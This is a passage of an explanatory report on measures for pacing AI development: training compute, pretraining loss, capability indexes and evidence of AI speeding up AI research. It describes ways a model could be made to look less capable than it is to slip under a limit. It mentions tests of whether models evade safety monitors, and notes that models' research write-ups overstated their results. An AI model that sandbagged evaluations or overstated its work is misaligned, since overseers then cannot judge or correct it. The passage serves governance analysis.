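General models are also starting to acquire the skills of specialised models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs that the laboratory tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for each of the five, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

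RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper. That rate and the 10.9% for GPT-6.2 come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable. Specialised models also supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's protein shapes and chose which candidates to test, so the 10.9% is the success rate of general and specialised models working together.

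GPT-6 did more of the work in the second experiment, which involved redesigning parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to their targets. Changing a working protein is easier than inventing one, which probably explains much of the higher rate.

On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model. A newer internal OpenAI model, also general-purpose, produced acceptable designs 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. These designs have not yet been made in a laboratory.

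This is some of the best evidence that general progress can produce a skill that once needed a dedicated model. It is less clear whether the skill came from general reasoning or from training on proteins. This distinction is similar to the one between Epoch AI's "deep" and "contingent" explanations. An index would give useful warning of the same skill in other developers' models only if the skill came from general reasoning.

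## Using a single measure to pace AI development

Pacing AI development means slowing it down, or stopping at agreed points, so that safety work can catch up. Companies that want to do this together must agree on how to measure progress, and a single number is the simplest choice. Their main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, perhaps faster than people can supervise. AI research is therefore the most important dangerous ability for a pacing measure to track.

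### Training compute

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations.

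A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. By this rule, a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over the European threshold.

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because it has to reserve the chips. Measuring compute doesn't require agreement on which benchmarks matter, and contaminated training data can't distort the measurement. Compute also tracks ability fairly well across models of very different sizes. In the *Safetywashing* data, it predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the composite score did.

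Epoch AI points out that better software lets developers reach a given capability with less compute, and Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 2.8 × 10²³ two years later. A fixed compute threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models every year, but lowering it would bring in many small developers.

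In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that many took far fewer, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On a plain reading, most of these models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although Anthropic remains covered if it has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates had usually been too high, so only people who can see the developer's records can know a model's training compute reliably.

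Laws that regulate models by their training compute also rest on the assumption that models improve mainly through larger pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that developers were already turning to other methods, such as having a model reason for longer before it answers. That extra computing happens each time somebody uses the model, so it doesn't count toward the training total.

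### A limit based on loss

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. The German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) notes that this left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

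Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any later training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to the fourth. Over N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. Lower is better. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

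OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Model or level | Loss | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
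| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

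It is much easier to identify afterwards which abilities appeared at which loss than to predict them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who says that nobody predicted where on this scale particular abilities would fall. OpenAI's expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 likewise gives a level but not the skills that will appear there. Pachocki lists the gap between loss and practical safety tests among the problems with his proposal. Another is that nobody knows how low loss can go.

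### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and published Anthropic's own, but he objects to using loss alone as a limit, mainly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report, gives his examples. The table lists the public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* beside those from Anthropic's internal index. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

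| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 142 |

On Anthropic's index, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o, which is about 19 months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year, but their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 scored clearly lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss, so a rule that stopped models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Measurement error is unlikely to explain this reversal, because the two models' 90%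 intervals on Epoch AI's index don't overlap (131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3). However, the two indexes share methods and some data, so they aren't fully independent.

These examples come from a period when OpenAI's loss hardly changed. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training. A measure that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in another. The examples are therefore good evidence that loss can't rank models with similar pretraining, but weaker evidence that the large fall in loss during 2026 is uninformative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of them a reasoning model, fit the expected pattern, as the one with the lower loss scored ten points higher.

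Kaplan partly agrees, saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model with a very low loss is probably quite capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too if its developer has trained it heavily afterwards. A limit meant to stop developers from building dangerous models needs the upper bound.

### Getting around the limit

Kaplan's second objection, as oaoage reports it, is that a developer can shift the loss figure by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Loss also depends on how the developer splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a total loss of 900 on a passage of 1,000 tokens, or 0.90 per token. If a new method splits the same passage into 900 tokens and the model predicts the passage equally well, its loss rises to 1.00 per token. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would avoid this.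 Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could have hidden some progress. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

Developers usually want their models to look good on tests, but under a limit on pre-training perplexity they would benefit from making a model look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing a Z, and since −ln 0 is infinite, so is its loss on ordinary text, even though the model could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but they would need access to the training code and data to catch subtler ones. They might also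 have to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. A ceiling on index scores would create the same incentive to make models look less capable.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues add that pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Developers would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they couldn't use. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole those methods, could catch up very quickly.

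Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do more good than harm. They argue that the time gained has value even if progress speeds up later, and that companies could add restrictions on other kinds of training once they had a working agreement. They would prefer a version that also limits research into better pretraining methods.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan wants to replace the single limit with several measures. One is a capability index calculated after all training. Developers would also test whether a model can evade safety monitors and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside each company, since many of the models that matter are unreleased. Amodei has separately proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a record-breaking model before using it for AI research.

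### Anthropic's capability index

Anthropic has used its own version of the Epoch index in risk assessments since Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, to detect whether AI has begun to accelerate its own development. If AI help doubled the pace of research, the index should start to climb about twice as fast, so Anthropic compares the slopes of the two trend lines described earlier. The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* gives the results for Mythos Preview in points a year.

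| Model at which the lines meet | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview. Only about two months separate it from Opus 4.6, so a slope of 67.4 amounts to a rise of about 11 points. If Mythos Preview's score were three points lower, the ratio would be about 3.1. The other two ratios draw on more models, so they are probably better estimates, and they are close to the doubling that Anthropic was looking for.

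Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was real but came from advances by human researchers. The index can't confirm this, because a good idea raises the score by the same amount whether a person or a model had it. The index also gives a late warning, because a new model's score reflects the research that went into making it. If that model can double the pace of research, the index won't show the speedup until the model's successors arrive.

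METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly. Its staff examined confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's staff had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so this measure is the hardest for outsiders to check even though it is the most relevant. According to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it.

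### General scores and research ability

More capable models generally do better at AI research tasks that a computer can score. In PostTrainBench, a model has ten hours and one graphics processor to improve a smaller model through further training. The best score rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), and Claude Fable 5 later reached 41.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% by itself and 44.7% with a company's specialised research software. The software put Opus 5 slightly ahead of Fable 5, but a general index would not show this gain because the model itself had not changed.

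METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes new time horizons and METR's own capability index, the MCI. The horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would make them ten times as long in a year. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks because the best models could do nearly all of the old ones. In March, Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at the November rate.

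Models did worse on METR's tasks that required judgement. Researchers asked them to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which is seldom possible for questions such as which experiment to run next. Most benchmarks also need answers that are easy to check, so a composite score mostly reflects the kind of work models do best.

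Epoch AI tested research ability more directly in October. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars. The models' write-ups also overstated their results.

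Both models came out after GPT-5.5, which scored about 158 on Epoch AI's general index, and before GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 at its release. Their general scores were probably in that range, among the highest at the time. A high general score therefore didn't mean that a model could do original research, and neither did Fable 5's strong result on PostTrainBench.

The experiment covered only one research problem, so the difference between 15% and 2% may be luck. The standard was also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, and most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. Two newer models came closer but still fell short, and they already knew about the method. A test of whether models can invent a method stops working once the method is in their training data, which makes the test hard to repeat.

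AI agents' success at ordinary research work is rising quickly. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), covers tasks inside the company, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated shares of those tasks that agents completed without human help. The last two rows come from fitting an S-shaped curve to the two results for each month, with task length on a logarithmic scale.

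| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length with 50% success (fitted) | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Task length with 80% success (fitted) | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The fitted figures are rough, especially those for 80% success, because each curve has only two points. They suggest that the task length the agents complete half the time doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's horizons, while the length they complete 80% of the time hardly changed.

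This helps explain a dispute about what general scores imply for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared companies' internal results with time horizons extrapolated from index scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that popular forecasts greatly overstate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The fitted figures support him on reliability, but not on the growth in the length of tasks that agents complete half the time.

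Naam acknowledges that some real tasks may be impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of them as written, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon would look very short. Researchers may also have learned to trust agents and so given them harder work in October than in March. Even so, converting an index score into hours of real research would have been badly misleading.

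The OpenAI results also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The effect on the pace of research depends on how much of the work they can take over. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

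1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Speeding up half of the work tenfold makes research 1.8 times as fast, and no speed-up of that half alone could more than double the pace. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes research 5.3 times as fast. In September OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If models became good at that kind of judgement, research could speed up sharply while a composite score based mostly on other skills rose only a little.

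### The case for one number

The best argument for using a single measure is that better measures may only be available too late. Developers know training compute before they begin and can track loss during pretraining. A capability index requires a finished model, and evidence that AI is speeding up research requires months of use. Kaplan says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore prevent developers from finishing a dangerous model, while a limit on index scores could only restrict what a company does with a model it has already trained.

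The delay matters because companies use their models internally before they release them. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include unreleased models from August, September and November, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model at the time. An index that outsiders calculate at release would not have included that advance.

Loss is also easy to measure and hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. A rule based on loss would leave a company less room for interpretation than a promise to show that its next model is safe. METR's assessment of Anthropic required privileged access, and the experts were still uncertain afterward.

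Companies could keep these advantages by setting limits on both loss and an index, and stopping at whichever they reached first. With limits of 0.89 for loss and 145 for Anthropic's index, GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss limit and o3 the index limit, while GPT-4o and o1 would have crossed neither. Those limits are easy to choose in hindsight, and the rule would also have stopped GPT-4.5 even though it was less capable than o1.
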